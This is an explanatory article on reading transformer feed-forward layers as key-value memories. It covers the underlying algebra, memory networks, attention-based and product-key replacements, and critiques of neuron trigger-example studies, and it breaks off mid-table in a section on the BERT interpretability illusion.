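# Feed-forward layers in transformers read as key-value memories

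## The feed-forward layer and the proposal to read it as a memory

The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It stacks attention layers and feed-forward layers, and the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the stack's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, usually cited as 2021) proposed that each feed-forward layer works as a memory. In this reading, one of the layer's two weight matrices holds keys, which match patterns in the text so far, and the other holds values, which the layer adds to the model's running state when a key matches. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for inspecting and changing language models, still uses this vocabulary,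 defining a neuron as a "key weight" paired with a "value weight".

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token in the sequence (d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer then computes another vector of the same length for each position and adds it to that position's current vector.

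In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Because layers only add to it, each layer's output stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (positive numbers that sum to one).

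Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and returns a sum of those positions' value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match.

Layers also normalise. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced the usual method in *Layer Normalization* (2016): subtract from the entries of a vector their mean, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and, in most versions, a learned shift. Vaswani and colleagues put this step after each layer's addition to the stream. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied it comes before the feed-forward layer, so that with r for the residual stream the order is

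x = LayerNorm(r), y = FF(x), new stream = r + y.

The layer therefore compares the keys with a rescaled copy of the stream but adds the values to the stream itself. Many analyses leave the normalisation out of their formulas. Elhage and colleagues justify this by arguing that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input.

### The layer and its size

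The feed-forward layer, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), takes the vector at one position and returns a vector of the same length. Vaswani and colleagues gave it the formula

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The first matrix, W₁, expands the input from 512 numbers to 2,048. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The second matrix, W₂, brings the result back to 512 numbers. The biases, b₁ and b₂, are constant vectors. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. The layer processes each position separately, using the same weights. Its only information about other tokens is what attention layers have already moved into the stream at that position, so a key that matches "a pattern in the text" is matching the information about that text contained in a single vector.

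Many later models replace ReLU with a smoother function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For large positive z, GELU is close to ReLU. As z decreases from zero, GELU dips slightly below zero and then rises back toward it; GELU(−1), for example, is about −0.16. GPT-2 uses GELU. Recent models such as Llama also add a third matrix to the feed-forward layer, which acts as a gate, as *MemoryLLM* (2026) describes. Geva and colleagues framed their proposal for the two-matrix layer.

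Geva and colleagues gave the feed-forward layer's size as their reason for studying it. An attention layer has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), each with d² entries summed over its parallel heads, for a total of 4d². The feed-forward layer has two matrices of d by 4d, for a total of 8d². In the 2017 model, where d = 512, each feed-forward layer has about 2.1 million weights and each attention layer about 1.0 million. This two-to-one ratio depends on the convention of making the hidden layer four times as wide as the stream, and it leaves out the token vectors. The language model that Geva and colleagues examined has 16 layers, d = 1,024 and 247 million parameters, of which about 134 million (54%) are in the feed-forward matrices.

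Yet most analysis of transformers had focused on attention, partly because feed-forward layers were harder to understand. A year later, Elhage and colleagues restricted most of their paper to models without feed-forward layers and reported much less success in understanding those layers.

### From two matrices to a sum over neurons

Without biases, the layer is y = V f(Kx), where x is a column vector and f is ReLU or GELU. The matrix K has one row per neuron, and V has one column per neuron. The vectors k_i and v_i are row i of K and column i of V, and each has d entries.

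Multiplying a matrix by a column vector gives the dot product of each row with that vector, so entry i of Kx is k_i · x. The function f acts on each entry separately, which gives neuron i the number f(k_i · x). Multiplying V by the vector of these numbers gives a sum of the columns of V, each scaled by its number. Hence

y = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i.

The vector k_i is the key of neuron i, v_i is its value, and the number f(k_i · x) is its coefficient for the input x, also called the neuron's activation. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and the value determines what it adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls the scaled value f(k_i · x) v_i a "sub-update".

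A layer with two dimensions and three neurons is small enough to work by hand. Take ReLU and the input x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Key | Key · input | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to y = (1, 4). If the input is the stream itself, adding y changes the stream to (3, 5). The example omits layer normalisation, which with only two dimensions would reduce every input to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. The dot product of neuron 3's key with the input is positive only when the second coordinate exceeds the first. The input (1, 2) meets this condition. Its coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, and the output is (3, 3).

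With GELU in place of ReLU, the first input gives coefficients of about 1.95, 0.84 and −0.16, and an output of about (0.68, 3.75). Neuron 3 now subtracts a little of its value instead of contributing nothing. Geva and colleagues, whose model used ReLU, describe the coefficients as non-negative, but GPT-2 uses GELU, so its coefficients can be negative.

The biases change this picture only a little. Each neuron's entry in b₁ shifts its dot product before f is applied, so a bias of −1 on neuron 2 would keep it inactive until the second coordinate passed 1. The vector b₂ has no key and is added to every output.

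### Memory networks

The words "key" and "value" came to feed-forward layers from an earlier type of network that stores things explicitly. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that reads a short list of statements and then answers a question about them. In one test problem, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the model must say where the apple is.

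The model turns each statement into two vectors, a memory vector m_i and an output vector c_i, and turns the question into a vector u. It takes the dot product of u with every m_i and applies a softmax to get weights p_i. The output of the lookup is the sum of the p_i c_i, which the model adds to u. It may then repeat the lookup with the new u, which matters in problems like Sam's, where the answer depends on more than one statement.

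Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, generalised this design and gave the pairs their present names. They argued that the key should be designed to match the question and the value to match the answer, and that the two need not come from the same text. For a database fact such as "Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott", the key is the film together with the relation, and the value is the director. They stored the reversed fact as a separate entry so that the model could also look up what Ridley Scott directed. On their set of about 100,000 questions about films, the key-value model's top answer was correct 93.9% of the time when it used a database, against 78.5% for a memory network without separate keys and values. When the models used Wikipedia articles, the figures were 76.2% and 69.9%.

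The feed-forward sum, Σ f(k_i · x) v_i, resembles the response of a memory network, Σ p_i c_i. Both compare an input with a list of vectors by dot product and return a weighted sum of a second list. The formulas differ only in that the memory network uses a softmax, which makes the weights sum to one.

A larger difference, which the formulas do not show, is where the entries come from. In a memory network, researchers choose what to store in each slot, such as a sentence or a fact, and anyone can read it. In a feed-forward layer, the entries come from training, which adjusts K and V together with every other weight to improve next-token prediction. Nothing in that procedure requires a single neuron to hold a single fact or anything else a person could name, so whether neurons do has to be tested by experiment.

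### Three claims in one proposal

Geva and colleagues took the comparison from a 2019 paper by Sukhbaatar and others, then asked what the memories contain. Their proposal combines three claims that should be considered separately.

Algebraically, a feed-forward layer computes a sum of values, each weighted by the match between its key and the input. This identity follows from the rules of matrix multiplication and holds even for an untrained layer with random weights, so no experiment can refute it, and it is not evidence that the layer has stored anything.

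Under the proposal, each key detects a particular pattern, or a small set of patterns, in the text up to the current token. This would be false if the texts that give a neuron its highest coefficients had nothing in common. Geva and colleagues tested it by asking graduate students to look for shared patterns in those texts.

The claim about values is also empirical, but bolder. A value has d entries, the same length as the stream, so one can multiply it by the model's output matrix as though it were the final vector and obtain a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues conjectured that these probabilities describe the tokens that tend to follow the key's pattern. In their example, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts most of its probability on "while". Their results support the conjecture mainly in the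 upper layers. In 2022 Geva and other colleagues offered a looser version, in which a value promotes a group of related tokens, such as words about breakfast, and need not predict the next token.

Either empirical claim can be true without the other. For example, a neuron might respond to a clear pattern but add a vector that later layers use in a way unrelated to the vocabulary, so its key would be readable but its value would not. Both claims may also hold for many neurons in one layer and few in another. Someone who says that feed-forward layers "are" key-value memories may mean the identity alone or all three claims together, and only the identity is certain.

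### Terms with more than one meaning

An attention layer also has keys and values, but it computes them from the tokens of the current text, so a longer text yields more of them. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are trained weights, the same for every text, and their number is fixed at 3,072 pairs per layer in the smallest GPT-2. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, distinguishes the two kinds in a footnote.

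Papers also differ on whether keys and values are rows or columns. With x written as a column, as above, keys are rows of the first matrix and values are columns of the second. Geva and colleagues write x as a row and transpose the first matrix in their formula, FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V, so both keys and values are rows. In *Locas* (2026), a method for adding new key-value pairs to a trained model, keys are columns and values are rows, as in the 2017 formula. In some papers, the labels don't match the stated shapes. The 2022 paper by Geva and others calls the values columns of a matrix whose stated shape makes them rows, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues has the same mismatch for both keys and values. Whatever the labels, the keys and values are the slices with d entries, since a key must be as long as the input and a value as long as the stream.

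The literature on feed-forward layers uses the word "key" in two conflicting ways. In the reading above, a key is the input weight vector of one neuron. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the coefficients, writing that the layer "first creates keys (activations)" from its input. Researchers who edit facts in trained models go further and treat the whole vector of coefficients as a single key into the second matrix. In the worked example, the first usage gives three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which stay the same for every input. The editors' usage gives one key, (2, 1, 0), which the layer produces only for the input (2, 1), and its value is the layer's entire output, (1, 4). Here, "activation key" means the whole vector of coefficients, and "key" alone means the input weights of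 one neuron.

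## Feed-forward layers as attention over fixed vectors

An attention layer and a feed-forward layer both compare a vector with a list of keys and return a weighted sum of values. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used this similarity to build language models without feed-forward layers. They begin with two changes that turn a feed-forward layer into an attention layer.

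### From ReLU to softmax

With its biases, the layer is y = V ReLU(Kx + b₁) + b₂. Dropping the biases leaves y = V ReLU(Kx). Replacing ReLU with softmax then gives

y = V softmax(Kx) = Σ_i a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(k_i · x) / Σ_j exp(k_j · x).

ReLU acts on each dot product separately. Softmax acts on the whole list, so each weight a_i depends on every key in the layer.

The feed-forward formula is almost that of an attention head, with the stream vector x as the query. The head also multiplies x by a query matrix W and divides each dot product by the square root of the key dimension. A feed-forward layer can get the same result without these steps by using different keys, because (Wx) · k equals x · (Wᵀk) and the division only rescales the keys. The remaining difference is that an attention head computes its keys and values from the text, while a feed-forward layer learns them in training.

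The observation is older than the 2019 paper. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit it to Vaswani and colleagues, citing an appendix in the third version of the transformer paper. The appendix compared the two formulas and described the feed-forward layer as attention over parameters, with ReLU in place of softmax. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced every feed-forward layer in an English-to-German translation model with multi-head attention over trained key-value pairs, keeping the number of weights the same. With 8 heads of 1,536 pairs each, the model scored 25.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With 16 heads of 512 pairs each, it scored 25.9. The ordinary transformer scored 25.8 and trained faster.

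Irie and colleagues get an attention formula a second way, by removing ReLU without replacing it. The layer becomes y = VKx, a sum of values weighted by raw dot products, some of them negative. This limits the layer more than replacing ReLU with softmax does, because VK is a single matrix and the layer can compute only linear functions of its input.

### What the swap changes

The table compares the two versions on three inputs, again using the layer with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and values (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights in the first row add up to slightly more than one because they are rounded.

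| Input | Dot products | ReLU coefficients | ReLU output | Softmax weights | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, −1 | 2, 1, 0 | (1, 4) | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | (0.29, 1.45) |
| (4, 2) | 4, 2, −2 | 4, 2, 0 | (2, 8) | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002 | (0.12, 1.76) |
| (−1, −2) | −1, −2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (0.58, 1.27) |

Doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the ReLU coefficients and the output. The softmax weights still sum to one, but the first neuron's share grows from 0.71 to 0.88. The output moves toward the first neuron's value, (0, 2), and never goes beyond it, however long the input gets. A ReLU coefficient can therefore measure how strongly a pattern is present, while a softmax weight measures only how one key's match compares with the others. In a real transformer, layer normalisation cancels any simple doubling of the stream, but ReLU and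 softmax still behave differently whenever the input turns toward a key and their dot product rises.

Softmax also makes each entry's weight depend on the other entries. Suppose the layer gains a fourth neuron with key (1, 1), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 3. Under ReLU the first neuron still contributes (0, 4), but under softmax the fourth neuron takes 0.66 of the weight and the first neuron's share drops from 0.71 to 0.24.

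The last row of the table covers an input that matches no key. The ReLU layer returns zero and leaves the residual stream unchanged. The softmax layer's weights must sum to one, so it still returns a mixture of values, mostly those whose keys came closest to matching. Training could work around this by producing an extra pair with a value near zero and a key that gets most of the weight when no other key matches, but a ReLU layer doesn't need such a pair.

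V softmax(Kx) uses the same matrices K and V as the feed-forward layer but computes a different function. The feed-forward layer is exactly attention over fixed vectors only if "attention" may include weights that don't sum to one.

### The all-attention network

Sukhbaatar and colleagues merged the attention and feed-forward layers, which Vaswani and colleagues had kept separate, into an all-attention layer with no feed-forward layer after it. Each head computes keys and values from the context in the usual way, then appends N trained key-value pairs, called persistent vectors because they are the same for every text. One softmax covers all the pairs, so a strong match in the context leaves less weight for the persistent pairs. With 500 tokens of context and 2,048 persistent pairs, for example, the softmax divides a total weight of 1 among 2,548 entries.

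The merged layer is as large as the pair of layers it replaces. Each head has its own N persistent keys and N persistent values, all of length d divided by the number of heads. Across all heads, these vectors add up to 2Nd weights, the same as a feed-forward layer with N neurons.

The main tests used Wikipedia text. On enwik8 and text8 (a simplified version with only lower-case letters and spaces), the model predicts one character at a time and is scored in bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode each character given the model's predictions. On WikiText-103 it predicts words and is scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures.

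| Data set | All-attention network | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.98 bits (114M weights) | Transformer with adaptive span: 0.98 (209M) |
| text8 | 1.08 bits (114M) | Transformer with adaptive span: 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity 20.6 (133M) | Transformer-XL: 24.0 (151M) |

"Adaptive span" means that each head learns how far back to attend, and the all-attention networks used it too. On the character data sets, the merged design did as well as the earlier one, or nearly so, with a little over half the weights. It is hard to tell how much of that saving came from the merger, because the comparison has no adaptive-span transformer of about 114 million weights. At small sizes, the models had nearly the same number of weights and similar results, with 1.01 against 1.02 on enwik8 at 39 million weights each and 1.11 for both on text8 at 38 million. The gain on WikiText-103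 is larger, but the persistent vectors may not account for all of it, because Transformer-XL lacked the adaptive span. A Transformer-XL with 257 million weights reached 18.3.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues then varied the number of persistent key-value pairs in the large text8 model. Without any, the model is a transformer with only attention layers, and it performed poorly. Removing the pairs also cut the model from 114 million weights to 38 million, so this test doesn't show whether it needed the pairs themselves or just more weights. With 1,024 pairs per layer, the model already performed well.

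Other variants changed how the fixed pairs combined with the context. Using separate softmaxes for the context and the persistent pairs worked worse than sharing one, as did reserving half the heads for each. The variant closest to the original derivation kept separate feed-forward layers and replaced their ReLU with softmax. To keep the number of weights similar, this model had 24 layers instead of 36 and feed-forward layers 3,072 units wide. It performed worse than the all-attention network, and the researchers concluded that changing ReLU to softmax is not enough by itself. But their comparison doesn't isolate the activation function, because the variant also had fewer layers and only one head for its fixed pairs. They also compared it with the merged network, not a ReLU transformer of the same size. The translation test by Vaswani and colleagues is closer to a direct comparison, and neither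 function was clearly better there.

These networks show that attention over trained key-value pairs can replace an ordinary feed-forward layer, at least as measured by next-token prediction, but not that the ordinary layer works the same way. Two networks can be equally accurate with quite different keys and values. The toy layer gives a reason to expect such differences, because ReLU lets any number of neurons contribute at full strength, or none contribute at all, and softmax does not.

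Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence when the replaced part mattered little to begin with. In *One Wide Feedforward Is All You Need*, Pires, Lopes and colleagues used a transformer with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They removed the decoder's feed-forward layers and made all the encoder's layers share a single one, and accuracy fell only modestly. Translation models have this two-part design, so the near-tie on BLEU may partly reflect redundancy in the layers that Vaswani and colleagues replaced. The language-model results are stronger evidence in this respect, because removing the fixed pairs made the model perform worse.

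### Product-key memory

If a lookup over fixed key-value pairs can replace a feed-forward layer, the number of pairs can grow far beyond the usual few thousand. But a feed-forward layer compares its input with every key, so a million keys would require a million dot products per token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids this in two ways.

The first is to read only a few entries. A small network turns the input x into a query q. The layer finds the k keys with the highest dot products with q (k = 32 in the main experiments), applies softmax to those k scores, and uses the results as weights to sum the corresponding values. The other entries contribute nothing to the output, and training on that input does not change their values. The layer has four heads, each with its own query and keys, that share one table of values.

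The second device finds the top k without checking every key. Each key has two halves, (c, c′), with c from one list and c′ from another. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, keys, each with its own value vector. The query also splits in two, so a key's score is q₁ · c + q₂ · c′. The layer scores the 2,048 half-keys, keeps the best k from each list and searches only their k × k combinations.

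The search is exact. If a half-key c is not among the best k in its list, then k other half-keys score at least as high. Joining each of them to the same c′ makes a full key that scores at least as high as (c, c′), so the search can discard c and still find the k highest-scoring full keys. For a million slots, it takes about a thousandth as many operations as a full search.

Lample and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer with such a memory in one to three layers of a transformer, which they trained on 28 billion words of news. With 1,024-dimensional vectors and no memory, a 12-layer model had a test perplexity of 17.7 and a 24-layer model 16.0. The 12-layer model with one memory of 262,144 slots reached 15.6 and ran almost twice as fast as the 24-layer model. With three memories, its perplexity fell to 14.5. The models with memories take little computation but have many weights. The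 values in one memory take up about 268 million weights, not far below the roughly 302 million in all the attention and feed-forward layers of the 24-layer model.

In their smaller experiments, on a 6-layer model, a memory of 16,384 slots did no better than the ordinary feed-forward layer, with a perplexity of about 23 in both cases. With a million slots, the perplexity fell to 19.8, but the model used only 25.8% of the slots. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the queries using statistics from a batch of inputs, increased slot use and lowered the perplexity to 18.0. The memory helped least in the first layer and most in the fifth, the second to last. The researchers suspect that a model needs some layers after the memory to process what it retrieves. If so, a retrieved value is often an intermediate result rather than a prediction.

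### Memory layers at larger scale

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) scaled the design to 64 million slots, or 128 billion weights. Their improved version, Memory+, replaces three feed-forward layers of a Llama-style model with memory layers that read from one shared table. It also multiplies the retrieved vector, entry by entry, by a function of the input, so the output is no longer just a sum of stored values.

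The table gives results, in percent, on two sets of factual questions for models with a base of 1.3 billion weights. "Dense" means an ordinary transformer. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in each layer and sends each token to only some of them.

| Model | Total weights | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3B | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.1 | 31.5 |
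| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4B | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 138.7B | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7B | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The 64-million-slot model comes close to the dense Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 7B trained on twice as much text and used ten times as many arithmetic operations. But the slot model has twenty times as many weights and still answers fewer questions correctly. Explicit slots thus reduce the computation needed for factual recall but increase the storage.

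The gains were smaller elsewhere. With a base model of 8 billion weights and one trillion training tokens, adding a memory raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.7 to 63.0. The score on MBPP, a set of programming problems, fell from 44.2 to 42.2.

In an ablation on a smaller base model, one memory layer gave a training loss of 2.11, three well-spaced layers gave 2.06, and six gave 2.11 again. All the memory layers read the same table, so each extra one removes dense weights without adding slots. Berges and colleagues conclude that a model needs both sparse and dense layers. A lookup that reads a handful of entries, then, does not do everything that feed-forward layers do. The all-attention network worked without dense layers, but its softmax gives some weight to every persistent pair, and it has these pairs in every layer.

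They also tested adding a fixed extra pair, always among the selected entries, to anchor the softmax when little or nothing else was retrieved. The gains were minor and inconsistent at larger sizes, so they left it out.

Because each token uses so few slots, researchers have started to use memory layers for learning after the main training. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) describes adding product-key memories of 16,384 slots each to three layers of Qwen, an open-weight language model. With four heads reading 16 slots each, a token selects at most 64 slots per layer, or 0.4% of them. The experiments test whether limiting new learning to so few entries preserves more of the model's existing ability but makes it learn the new task less well. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) have the model update the selected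 slots by gradient descent while it reads a text. In a test that hides a fact in a long document, their model handled 128,000 tokens of context after training on sequences of 4,000. Because the entries in such a layer are no longer fixed, it falls somewhere between a feed-forward layer and attention to the context.

### Lookup by token alone

In all these designs the query depends on the context, because attention has already written to the stream. *MemoryLLM* removes that dependence. Its attention layers read the stream as usual, but each feed-forward layer receives only the original embedding of the current token, X₀, after a layer normalisation of its own:

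X_{L+1} = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN_L(X₀).

The word "bank" thus gets the same feed-forward output in a text about rivers as in one about money. Because the vocabulary is finite, one can compute every output in advance and replace the layers with a lookup table indexed by token and layer. For the largest model, with 24 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 128,256 tokens, the table holds about 6.3 billion numbers, compared with about 0.8 billion feed-forward weights. But the table can be stored on disk, and the model loads only the rows it needs.

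Losing context makes perplexity worse. After 50 billion training tokens from the web corpus C4, a conventional model with 737 million weights scored 19.7 on that corpus, and a MemoryLLM of the same total size scored 22.1. If the feed-forward weights are not counted, since the table replaces them, the MemoryLLM has 245 million active weights and beats a conventional model of 265 million, which scored 23.2. A compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM puts three-eighths of the feed-forward weights in a layer that reads the stream and keeps five-eighths in the token memory. At the largest size, about 1.2 billion weights in total, it came close to the conventional model. In this setting, more than half the feed-forward weights could work without context, but the rest needed it.

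*MemoryLLM* also reports a test of the token memory's role, in which the researchers multiplied the feed-forward outputs by a factor that they lowered from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell by 70%, and perplexity on WikiText-2 more than doubled. Accuracy on four tasks that they class as reasoning fell by between 1% and 11%. They infer that the memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the model was poor at some of the reasoning tasks from the start. Its initial accuracy on Winogrande, which offers two options per question, was 52%, barely better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall from training data, since the model can use the passage to predict the word.

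*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaces each feed-forward layer with 128 learned vectors, called centroids, and a 128 × 128 matrix of preferences for moving from one centroid to another. The layer first spreads a total weight of one over the centroids nearest to the input, which gives a source distribution. It then combines the movement preferences with a second comparison between input and centroids to get a target distribution. The layer subtracts the average of the centroids under the source distribution from their average under the target distribution, then applies layer normalisation and a learned scaling to get the output. The weights in this difference sum to zero, so the output is a direction in which to move the stream rather than a stored value. The difference is zero when the two distributions are identical, but the layer normalisation rescales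 small differences, which undoes much of that advantage.

The network has 82.2 million weights and reached a validation perplexity of 36.6 on web text, compared with 26.9 for a conventional model with 103.0 million. Switching off the memory in the trained network made its output collapse into repetition, so the network depends on it. But Zanarini and colleagues compare models of different sizes, and the gap is wide enough that their result is better evidence of how easily one can inspect such a layer than of how well it replaces a feed-forward one.

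## Keys and what they respond to

Geva and colleagues claimed that the keys of an ordinary feed-forward layer match patterns in the text. Replacing such layers with explicit lookups does not show whether this is true. Most of the evidence comes from the texts that give a neuron its highest coefficients, and how much those texts can show depends on what counts as detecting a pattern.

### Sensitivity, selectivity and effect

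A key that detects a pattern meets three conditions. Its coefficient is high when the pattern is present (sensitivity), is low when the pattern is absent (selectivity), and affects the model's output. The third condition is needed because a neuron could follow a pattern closely even if later layers don't use what it adds.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measures both sensitivity and selectivity. It treats a description such as "years between 2000 and 2003" as a claim that the neuron is active (has a coefficient above zero) on all strings that match the description and on no others. Precision is the share of matching strings on which the neuron is active, so it measures sensitivity. Recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that match the description, so it measures selectivity. The paper uses the terms this way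 because it treats the description as a prediction about the neuron. Treating the neuron as a detector of the pattern would swap the two names.

Suppose the description is "days of the week", and the neuron is active on five of the seven days and on five unrelated words. Precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and recall is 5/10, or 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.59. To measure the neuron's effect, Huang and colleagues change its activation and check whether the model's next token changes to match.

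### The trigger-example experiment

Geva and colleagues asked people to find the patterns that keys respond to. They used a 16-layer ReLU model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million tokens. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, and therefore 65,536 keys. The researchers sampled 160 of them, ten from each layer.

Geva et al. (2021) computed each sampled key's coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training text. The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest dot products for each key and called them trigger examples. For each key, a single graduate student in language processing then read the 25 prefixes, described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them, marked which prefixes contained it, and labelled it as shallow (a recurring word or sequence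 of words) or semantic (a recurring topic).

The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the prefixes often shared their last word. In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns were semantic. The table gives five examples.

| Layer | Neuron | Pattern | Label | One trigger example |
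|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | In German service, they were used as substitutes |
| 6 | 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | Bombers flying missions to Rabaul and other Japanese bases |
| 10 | 2997 | A "part of" relation | Semantic | He was also a part of the Indian delegation |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until |
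| 16 | 1935 | TV shows | Semantic | From the original NBC daytime version, archived |

Geva and colleagues published all 25 prefixes for one key, neuron 895 in layer 5. The annotator listed a shallow pattern, the 21 prefixes that end in the word "press", and a semantic pattern, the four that concern the press or the news. Three of those four also end in "press". Three prefixes match neither pattern, and two of them end in "switched". The 21 prefixes use "press" in several senses, including pressing a button, the news media and a wrestling move, so this key seems to respond more to the word than to its meaning.

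The list also shows how much the identified patterns depend on the annotator. The annotation has a news pattern, which fits four of the 25 prefixes, but no pattern for games, although eleven prefixes contain a form of "player" or "game".

Geva and colleagues also tested the difference between lower and upper layers without annotators. They sampled 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, and took the top 50 prefixes for each. They removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured the relative change in the key's coefficient. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first. Removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with upper-layer keys responding to a topic spread over the prefix.

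Because the researchers changed the input, this test shows that the coefficient depends on the last token. But the test's design causes some of the drop. With the last token removed, the layer computes the coefficient at the previous position, where the residual stream starts from a different token's vector. The prefixes also already had exceptionally high coefficients, so almost any change was likely to lower them.

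### What the highest coefficients leave out

A neuron's 25 trigger examples are about one in four million of the more than 100 million prefixes. A typical prefix gives a positive coefficient to between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer of the same model, so the average neuron must be active on a similar share of prefixes, and its trigger examples describe almost none of that activity.

Suppose a pattern occurs in 1,000 of a million prefixes, and a key has a coefficient above 5 on all 1,000 and between 0 and 5 on 10% of the others. All 25 trigger examples contain the pattern, so an annotator would record full coverage. But the key is active on 100,900 prefixes, and less than 1% of them contain the pattern. The key is sensitive to the pattern but hardly selective for it, unless one counts only coefficients above 5.

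These middling coefficients may have their own meanings. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), single neurons often respond to several concepts, and the activations for each concept tend to fall within a particular range. If so, a neuron's top-activating examples show only the concept with the highest range and miss the others.

Trigger examples give even less information about sensitivity. A prefix that ends in "press" but has a low coefficient for neuron 895 cannot appear among the top 25, however many such prefixes the training text contains.

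The threshold for a pattern was also low, at 3 of 25 prefixes. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to recur that often among randomly drawn sentences, but such sentences are a weak comparison. All 25 prefixes have vectors that lie far along the same direction, and texts with similar vectors tend to resemble one another whether or not that direction is a key. A better control would have annotators read the top prefixes for both keys and random directions, without knowing which were which. Geva and colleagues report no such control.

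Even the difference between lower and upper layers might not come from the keys. In the first layers, the residual stream consists largely of the current token's own vector, so a random direction might also pick out prefixes that end in the same word. The annotations also show only that certain texts have high coefficients, not that the model uses those coefficients when it processes the texts.

### The interpretability illusion

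In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a random-direction control on a different model, BERT, a Google transformer built to represent text rather than generate it. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they took the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a marker standing for the whole sentence, and they called each entry a neuron.

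Annotators read sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the sentences with the highest values for one neuron, the sentences furthest along a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

| Ten sentences from one data set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
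| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

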